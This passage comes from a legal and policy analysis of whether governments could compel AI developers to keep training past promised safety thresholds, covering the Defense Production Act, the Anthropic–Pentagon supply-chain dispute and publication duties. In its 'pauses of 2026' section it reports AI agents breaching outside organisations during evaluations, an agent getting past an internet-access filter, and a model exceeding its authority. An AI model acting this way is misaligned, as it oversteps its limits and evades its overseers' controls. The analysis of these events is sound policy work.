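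Most uses of the Act have been less controversial. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists gas and electricity for California utilities, food and housing after Hurricane Maria, and infant formula during the 2022 shortage. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that when President Trump invoked the Act for munitions during the war with Iran, he used a section on voluntary agreements between companies. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the Act had never served "to compel a company to produce a product that it's deemed unsafe". An order to break the promise to stop would do that. The government would have no earlier case to rely on, although the lack of a precedent does not make such an order unlawful.

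The Act has few conditions that would slow a determined president. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings that the president must make first: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant disruption to the civilian market. But the text of the Act seems to require these findings only when the president controls the general distribution of a material on the civilian market, so an order to a single AI company may not need them.

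A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), gives companies some grounds for refusing a rated order (one with a government priority rating). A company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The own-use ground seems to fit a model that a developer has trained but never released. However, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order despite any of these grounds.

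Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under these powers faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with revenues in the billions, but a prison sentence would be serious for its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignored one would be in contempt.

### Constitutional and statutory limits

A developer's best statutory argument is that the Act does not clearly authorise the government to demand a product the company does not make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think it does. Baker replies that if Congress intended such a power, it should have said so clearly. The major questions doctrine supports him, because courts are sceptical when the executive uses ambiguous wording to claim a power of great economic or political importance. The government answers that Congress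 plainly meant the Act to direct private industry. This is a good answer for priority orders, but it gets weaker the further a demand moves from products already on sale.

A company might also invoke its First Amendment right to free speech. If its choices in training a model are a form of expression, an order to retrain the model could force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends. How the principle applies to training a language model is an open question.

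Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because he concluded that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI developer than it had against Apple.

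In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take control of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He relied on his constitutional powers rather than a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson argued that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had rejected a general power to seize businesses in labour disputes.

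In Truman's time, the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A military draft law from 1948 still allows the president to take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A government could try to apply that law to a military version of a model, though Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind. Otherwise, a forced takeover of a developer would probably need a new statute. *Youngstown* would not prevent the government from buying a controlling stake from willing shareholders.

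### Four demands, from strongest to weakest

The government's legal position depends on what it demands. Rozenshtein analyses the demands for priority access, access without contractual restrictions, and retraining. A demand to continue a halted training run raises many of the same issues and some additional ones.

| Demand | Government's legal position | Company's best argument | Conflict with the stop promise |
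|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to an existing model | Strong | Little to say if the model is already on sale | None if the model's risk is below the thresholds |
| Access on new terms | Uncertain, perhaps slightly in the government's favour | The restrictions are part of the product | Only if the restrictions kept the risk below a threshold |
| Retraining without safeguards | Weak | A retrained model is a new product, and training may be protected speech | Likely if no other mitigation is sufficient |
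| Continuing a halted training run | Weakest, unless a contract already covers the model | The company does not supply the item and considers it unsafe | Direct |

If the government wants the same model without contractual limits on its use, it can argue that only the terms have changed. The allocation power supports this argument because it allows the president to set conditions. The company can reply that it does not sell an unrestricted service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither side has an easy case, though the breadth of the allocation power may favour the government.

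An order to retrain a model looks much more like an order for a new product. The government has one textual argument, which is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a "critical technology item" and retraining could be described that way. The major questions doctrine and the First Amendment would both count against that reading.

An order to continue a halted run would be less intrusive in one respect, because the company could keep its own data, methods and safeguards. That would weaken the company's free-speech argument. The government could also point out that the company had planned the run anyway, so the order changed only the date. But the company does not supply half-trained models, and the government would be managing its research. Officials would also have to explain to a judge why national defence required work that the developer had stopped as too dangerous.

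An existing contract would change this considerably. If a developer had agreed to deliver a new model by a set date, a priority rating on that contract would come close to the Act's ordinary use. A company that wants to remain free to stop should therefore be careful about promising future models to a defence ministry.

The government's legal basis is strongest for demands that are compatible with the promise to stop, and weakest for an order to continue. This is only some comfort to signatories, because a company with a good chance of winning in court may still prefer not to fight its own government. Rozenshtein points out that a threat only has to be credible enough to change a company's behaviour, and he quotes Baker's remark that available authority can be "sufficient leverage" even if no one invokes it.

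### The Act's expiry date

The Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. In November, Congress extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress later extended them again, to 30 September 2026.

A stopgap spending law set the current deadline. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the clause that replaces 30 September with 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law at the beginning of September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

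Congress had not agreed on a further extension by 3 December, when The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) described government funding and the annual defence policy bill as unfinished business. The White House had suggested a stopgap that could run to 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A new stopgap could extend the Act along with government funding, as the September law did, but if it extended only funding, the Act would lapse.

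The defence bill could also extend the Act, but it is moving slowly. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the House passed its version in July and the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version. In June, the Alabama congressman Palmer (2026) proposed a longer extension, until September 2031, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

The DPA Modernization Act would extend the DPA to the same date, but would let the president use its compulsory powers only in a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart in mid-August. The emergency requirement may be a modest obstacle, because presidents declare national emergencies often and on broad grounds. It would at least make a president put the claimed emergency on record before ordering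 a laboratory to resume training.

A lapse would not end every obligation. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, the law firm Haynes Boone's analysis of the 2025 lapse, concluded that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but could arguably still place rated orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating. During a lapse, a developer without such a contract would be fairly safe from a new order, but a developer with one might still receive an order under it.

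### Chinese and British powers of direction

The three Chinese signatories face a state with broader powers and fewer outside checks. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 requires organisations to accept the requisition of civilian resources when the state mobilises, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to support intelligence work even in peacetime. Neither law was written for AI training. Officials may seldom need them, because companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public already depend on regulators' approval. A company trying to keep its promise to stop would also be much less likely to persuade a court to suspend an official order.

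Britain has no close equivalent of the Defense Production Act. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations in a serious emergency, including war or terrorism, and these can allow property to be requisitioned. The regulations lapse within seven days of being laid before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones, but the short limits make the power poorly suited to a training run that lasts months. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can also give a telecommunications operator a secret national security notice, but it is doubtful that this power extends to training a model. These laws matter mainly for Google DeepMind.

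### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work for safety reasons between July and September 2026. OpenAI first paused after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the attack to OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that act with some independence, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

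OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and Axios reported it in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's largest planned run of this type remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Two days later, it began releasing the model with restrictions on advanced cyber use. Paragraph IV allows a company to proceed this way if it judges its mitigations sufficient.

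Another pause followed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. An AP report instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

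The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

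No government ordered either company to continue. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in September Trump even cited the Defense Production Act as one of the laws that already allowed the government to rein in AI. The pauses therefore show that developers will stop for a while when they are free to, but they reveal little about how developers would respond to pressure to continue.

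The pauses are also imperfect examples of the promise to stop, because they look more like the processes in the first half of paragraph IV, in which a developer waits until it can judge the residual risk acceptable. The companies had lost control of agents or found that a model exceeded its authority, and they expected better safeguards to solve the problem. None of them announced that mitigations "cannot be applied".

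### An order to resume a training run

Suppose that on 18 August the US government had wanted OpenAI to start its largest planned run at once, because intelligence suggested that a foreign laboratory was about to take the lead. Suppose also that OpenAI had assessed the residual risk as above its threshold. Paragraph IV would apply only under this second assumption, which goes further than anything OpenAI said about the actual hold.

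As a customer, the Defense Department could ask OpenAI to begin and hint that future contracts depended on the answer. OpenAI could refuse and keep its promise at some commercial cost. If it agreed, it would break the promise, and it could hardly blame the government, because it was free to refuse.

A compulsory order would probably be a rated order for the model that the run was meant to produce. Commerce Department rules would give OpenAI 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. Even the shorter period would have lasted until 1 September, after the actual hold ended. A two-week pause could therefore end before the company had to answer, but an open-ended one like September's would give the government time to insist.

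If OpenAI rejected the order because it did not supply the item, the Commerce Department could direct it to accept. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. That delay matters more for training than for a contract term, because a court can restore a contractual restriction after a few weeks but cannot easily undo what a model has learned. The new weights would exist even if OpenAI won. The company would have the best chance of keeping its promise if it went to court before the training run began.

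If OpenAI lost and resumed the run, it would be in open breach, because its own assessment would show that the model was above its unchanged published threshold. Everyone who knew about the order would know why the company had continued.

After a takeover, the same assessment would go to an official who wanted the run to proceed. The official could accept the assessment and order the run anyway, which would be as clear a breach as the one under a compulsory order. More likely, the official would ask for a new assessment that accounted for the laboratory's stricter security, then sign a finding that the residual risk was acceptable. Under paragraph IV, "they" would have assessed the risk and decided to continue. Engineers might object, but their objections would carry no weight under the text.

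### Ways to avoid an open breach

A government could raise the threshold, which outsiders could see, or it could declare the mitigations adequate. Paragraph IV requires the signatory to make an assessment but sets no standard of evidence, so a weak argument leads to the same permission as a strong one. State control might make a weak argument sound better. Officials could count a closed network, armed guards and security clearances as mitigations. These measures partly address the theft of weights, but they do little about a model that acts outside its authority on the network where it runs. Outsiders would need to see the assessment to know which risk the officials had in mind.

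A government could also move the work to a body that has not signed the Commitments, which apply to named organisations and contain no clause on successors, contractors or state laboratories. The developer could stop as promised while a national laboratory continued training from a copy of the weights. The handover might count as deployment, which the Commitments do not define, and the developer would have to explain how it fitted with its promise to secure unreleased weights. If the developer refused to hand over anything, officials might try to use the allocation power over "facilities" to assign its computing cluster to a non-signatory, which would own the resulting model, though it is uncertain whether the power extends that far.

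Keeping the assessment secret hides a breach but does not prevent it. Governments already keep some tests of frontier models secret. An executive order of June 2026 told three agencies to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models the government asks to examine before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The arrangement is voluntary, lasts up to 30 days and creates no licensing power. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that by mid-October the administration had not published its AI framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The benchmark is not a threshold for intolerable risk, and hiding details that would help an attacker can be justified. But if a government used a similar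 classified test to decide whether a training run could continue, outsiders would know neither the limit nor the result.

These methods work best together. A state laboratory that never signed the commitments has no published threshold to raise, and if its assessments are secret, it does not need a persuasive argument that its mitigations are adequate.

### Compulsion as a defence

A company that continued under a valid order might argue that it had not broken its promise to stop, because the promise could only cover its own decisions. This argument has some support in law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a government order can excuse a party from performing if both sides had assumed that no such order would come. A party that caused the problem or accepted the risk of it is not excused. Section 707 of the Defense Production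 Act goes further and protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Haynes Boone notes that this protection continues when most of the Act lapses.

Those rules decide who has to pay, and nobody could sue a signatory under the Commitments anyway. Whether the company kept its promise depends on the text, which has no exception for legal compulsion. The drafters included exceptions in paragraph VII, on transparency, and could have made the promise to stop subject to the law of the home country, but did not. They may never have considered the question, since they treated governments as advisers throughout.

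It is fairer to say that a company that obeys the order has broken its promise but may not deserve much blame. The public was relying on the company not to develop the model, and the order does not make the model less dangerous. How much blame the company deserves depends on what it did before and after the order. It has a reasonable excuse if it challenged the order and did no more than the order required. Its excuse is weaker if it had earlier signed a contract for the same model, because it then helped create the power that the government used.

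The defence also requires an actual order. A company that gives in to a threat, or to the prospect of losing a contract, has still made a choice, even if it was a hard one. After a takeover, the defence means almost nothing for the organisation as a whole, because the officials who would claim they had no choice are the ones who gave the order.

A signatory could state in advance, in its safety framework, that it would challenge any government order to exceed a threshold, comply only as far as the law required, and announce that it had departed from its commitment unless the law forbade it. This would not stop a government that won in court, but it would give employees and the public a standard for judging whether the company had been forced to continue.

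## Safeguards trained into a model, and military demands for unrestricted use

Governments will probably ask for fewer restrictions on an existing model more often than they order a halted training run to resume. Such a request concerns paragraph III, in which signatories promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations. One of its two examples of a mitigation is "modifying system behaviours", which for a language model mostly means training it to refuse certain requests. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed what restrictions a developer may place on a model it sells to the military, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

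### A refusal as a supplier's veto

To train a refusal, a developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. The learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so users cannot turn it off with a setting. Because the model also generalises from the examples, it may refuse a lawful request that resembles a forbidden one, and nobody can list in advance every request it will refuse.

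A restriction in a contract leaves the software able to do the task, so an officer who believes that an emergency justifies a prohibited use can go ahead and settle any legal dispute later. A refusal trained into the model blocks the use immediately. Suppose a base commander planning an evacuation asks a model how a nerve agent would drift across a nearby town, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to withhold help with chemical weapons. The commander may reasonably see this as a supplier's veto over a lawful task, decided months earlier by people who knew nothing about the emergency.

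Paragraph III doesn't prescribe any particular mitigation, so a developer could take some refusals out of a military version and rely on vetted users and a closed network instead, provided the risk stayed below its threshold. A military demand conflicts with the promise only if no other measure could replace the refusals.

### Anthropic's contract and the February ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

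The terms for military users were looser than the public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

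A contract clause that permits any lawful use sets a different test from the one in the Commitments. A lawful use can still carry a risk that the developer's safety framework treats as intolerable, and the clause makes no exception for such uses. It may leave trained refusals in place, however, since permission to use a model for a task does not guarantee that the model will perform it.

Trust broke down over a military operation as well as the contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports that said the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the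 use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

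The formal designation came on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' military work. The two sides had nearly agreed by then. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* quotes an email of 4 March in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" and that the only change he still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". Mowshowitz thinks the remaining disagreement was about domestic surveillance.

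### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws that define the term differently. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that has exclusive jurisdiction over it.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
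|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Bad motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
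| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the designation rested almost entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while similar usage restrictions were in force. She thought a genuine fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to compel supply, which implied that Claude was essential. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

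Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the second statute much more broadly. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates its design and denies the customer a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

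The majority also had to explain how a company without access to a deployed model could endanger it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reports. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through training, the department could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk.

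This part of the reasoning has little factual basis. Lin had found that the military usage terms were purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. The refusals that the government stressed in her court came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The appeals court cited refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's ruling therefore seems to rest largely on what Anthropic might train into a future military model.

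Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the verbs beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

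The contrast between the statutes supports the majority's reading, because Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in one and "any person" and "manipulate" in the other. But that reading has no obvious limit. According to a legal analysis in National Law Review, it could cover an online software provider simply because the provider can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Henderson's reading avoids that result and is, on balance, more convincing.

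Neither court recognised a right to sell to the government on the company's own terms. The free-speech ruling in California protects a developer that publicly criticises the government, and presumably one that publicly explains its thresholds. It gives much less protection to a developer that refuses a contract clause without commenting publicly.

### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic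 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

There was no sign of a settlement by then. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, although RedState's account lists it as a permitted use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California ruling had led to a permanent injunction, but the exclusion under the other statute remains in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

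### What Anthropic kept and lost

Anthropic's two prohibitions were terms in a usage policy, not thresholds under the Commitments. The company could probably have dropped both without breaking any of the Commitments' eight paragraphs. Its argument about autonomous weapons resembled a risk assessment because it rested on testing and the consequences of a mistake, but Anthropic had not tied it to a published level of intolerable risk.

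The D.C. Circuit also upheld only an exclusion from procurement. No judge ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude or to supply it without restrictions. A developer that considers a safeguard essential can tolerate this legal position because it can keep the safeguard, even though it loses the customer.

Keeping the safeguard may still be expensive. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many of its business customers are also military contractors. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that the Justice Department told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work. Some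 may still remove Claude altogether because they can't easily separate that work from their military work.

Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, could absorb the loss. A smaller signatory that relied on defence contracts might give in before the Pentagon issued a designation.

### Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse

The majority's definition would cover a safeguard against biological misuse as well as it covered Anthropic's usage terms. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen more contagious has arranged how the model operates and has declined to allow a function. The safeguard may be the only thing keeping the risk below a published threshold, but the majority held that the reasons for a refusal don't matter.

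Even if the definition is met, the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A developer with a biological safeguard has a better chance of avoiding exclusion at this stage. The Biological Weapons Convention bans much of what such a model would refuse to help with, so those tasks would not be lawful uses. The lawful tasks it would refuse are mainly protective research by a fairly small group of specialists, whom the developer could vet and give a separate version of the model. The CDC episode is a useful precedent because Anthropic and the agency solved the problem without an exclusion.

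A court might still defer to the Pentagon. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude. If a secretary doesn't have to examine individual uses, a developer will have difficulty proving that a narrower solution would have worked.

Armed forces are more likely to contest cyber safeguards, because they lawfully attack enemy networks and want capabilities that developers withhold from the public. A military customer could argue that OpenAI's restrictions on advanced cyber use of GPT-6 Astra deny it a function of the model. Developers may often accept this argument for vetted users, as Anthropic did when it allowed offensive operations in its military terms. However, vetting users does not prevent a model from attacking systems on its own initiative.

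The same reasoning could apply to safeguards that protect the military from its own software. A model that stops and asks for approval when its authority is unclear might also "fail to engage" at a bad moment. Commanders have good reasons to want this pause for approval, but under the majority's definition the developer has still manipulated the product. So in practice, the secretary would decide which safeguards count as security risks.

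### Elected control and unreliable models

The government's practical argument is that soldiers need equipment that behaves predictably. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, government lawyer Eric Hamilton told the California court that Anthropic might object to an operation and "manipulate the software" instead of merely complaining. Michael went further in remarks quoted in Albergotti's (2026) *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, saying he didn't want the defence company Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from its developer's constitution and culture.

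That second objection concerns the model's training as a whole, so no change to a contract could meet it. The objection is also too broad, because every developer trains its models to prefer some answers to others. By that reasoning, the Pentagon would have to distrust every developer's models or train its own.

The constitutional argument is stronger. Decisions about force should belong to people whom voters can hold to account, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

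Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

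The reliability argument deserves considerable weight, since a developer usually knows its model's failures better than a new customer does. But it supports a warning more clearly than a permanent ban, because armed forces routinely test imperfect weapons and decide which failure rates to accept, and the Pentagon has its own rules on autonomous weapons. The surveillance argument is more political. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to decide what the law should allow. But people under secret surveillance can seldom challenge it, so a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks that works in time.

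The argument about a veto depends largely on whether the customer has alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. If so, Anthropic could not stop an operation by refusing to sell. The arrangement Michael described in a court declaration would be closer to a real veto. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is accurate, commanders were right to reject the arrangement. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions.

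OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, signed on the evening of Anthropic's ban, suggests that trained refusals were not the main obstacle. Mowshowitz's *AI #158* reports that the agreement let OpenAI choose its own safety measures and refuse requests. Amodei dismissed those protections as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. They are still restrictions that a supplier puts into its product, and the D.C. Circuit later treated such restrictions as manipulation.

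### Government-only versions

The obvious compromise is a separate model for government customers. Lin's order describes how Claude Gov differs from the public version. The public model has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the detection layer only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The usage policy also has fewer restrictions.

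This arrangement addresses several of the military's concerns. The customer can test the model before approving it, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down once it is in use. Specialists are less likely to run into refusals meant for the general public. But Anthropic gives up most of its ability to notice misuse or respond to it.

The Commitments cover a government version of a model if it is close enough to the frontier, but a signatory's published safety case may not. If a company concludes that its public model is safe enough because real-time filters block dangerous answers, that conclusion doesn't apply to a version whose monitor cannot block anything. The company would need a second assessment based on who can use the government version, what they could do with it and how well the network protects it. If the company sets a separate threshold for that version, it should say so,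 because readers of its framework may otherwise assume that the published safeguards apply to every version.

Monitoring after deployment is harder to replace. A developer that can't see the prompts has to rely on its own tests and the customer's reports to track how close the model is to a threshold. A contract could require the government to report serious incidents and unexpected capabilities without revealing the operations involved. It could also let the developer withhold the next version if those reports stopped, although under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning that clause might also count as a supply chain risk.

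Fewer refusals also make a stolen model more dangerous, because a thief would have less training to undo before using it for an attack. Strong security for unreleased weights, paragraph III's other example of a mitigation, therefore matters more for a government version than for the public one.

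## Publishing safety frameworks under classification rules

A developer that builds a government-only model has to decide what to tell the public about it. The Commitments contain three promises to publish, and only one has an exception for sensitive information. In the United States, whether the government can stop a developer from keeping these promises depends mainly on who owns or controls the information. Secrecy law mostly does not cover a private company's findings about its own model unless the company accepts classified work or the government takes over the company.

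### Three promises to publish

Paragraph VII commits signatories to public transparency. In the preamble, they also promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" and to disclose any change of approach, "including their reasons, through public updates".

Each promise leads to a different kind of document. The framework sets out the developer's rules. A developer usually reports on its implementation in a system card, which is released with a new model and describes the tests and safeguards. The explanation of a change may be only a few lines in a version history. If a government allowed publication of the framework but suppressed the other documents, the public could not tell whether the developer followed its published rules.

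Signatories must provide the transparency in paragraph VII "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or would disproportionately reveal sensitive commercial information. The promises to publish a framework and to give reasons for changing it have no such exception. A company could try to extend the exception to the framework, because paragraph VIII describes the framework as set out "under I-VI", the same paragraphs that paragraph VII covers. This is a fair argument for removing a dangerous passage from a framework, but a poor one for concealing the reasons for a change, because the preamble makes that promise separately.

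AGORA's copy of the text also lists "current best practices" that signatories agree to implement. One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is close to a promise to publish system cards. This practice has no exception either, though a company could argue that best practice allows some redactions.

The exception is broad. The words "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" clearly limit commercial secrecy, but they may not limit secrecy about risk. If they don't, any increase in risk would justify withholding information, however useful its disclosure would be. The text also doesn't specify whose risk counts. Elsewhere the word refers to harm that a model might cause, which is the natural reading here too. A defence ministry might prefer to include the risk of losing a military advantage, which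 would cover almost anything a rival could learn from.

The phrase "insofar as" is the most useful limit because it lets a signatory withhold only the part that would increase risk. If one paragraph of a test report describes a new way to attack a power grid, the company can remove that paragraph but should publish the rest.

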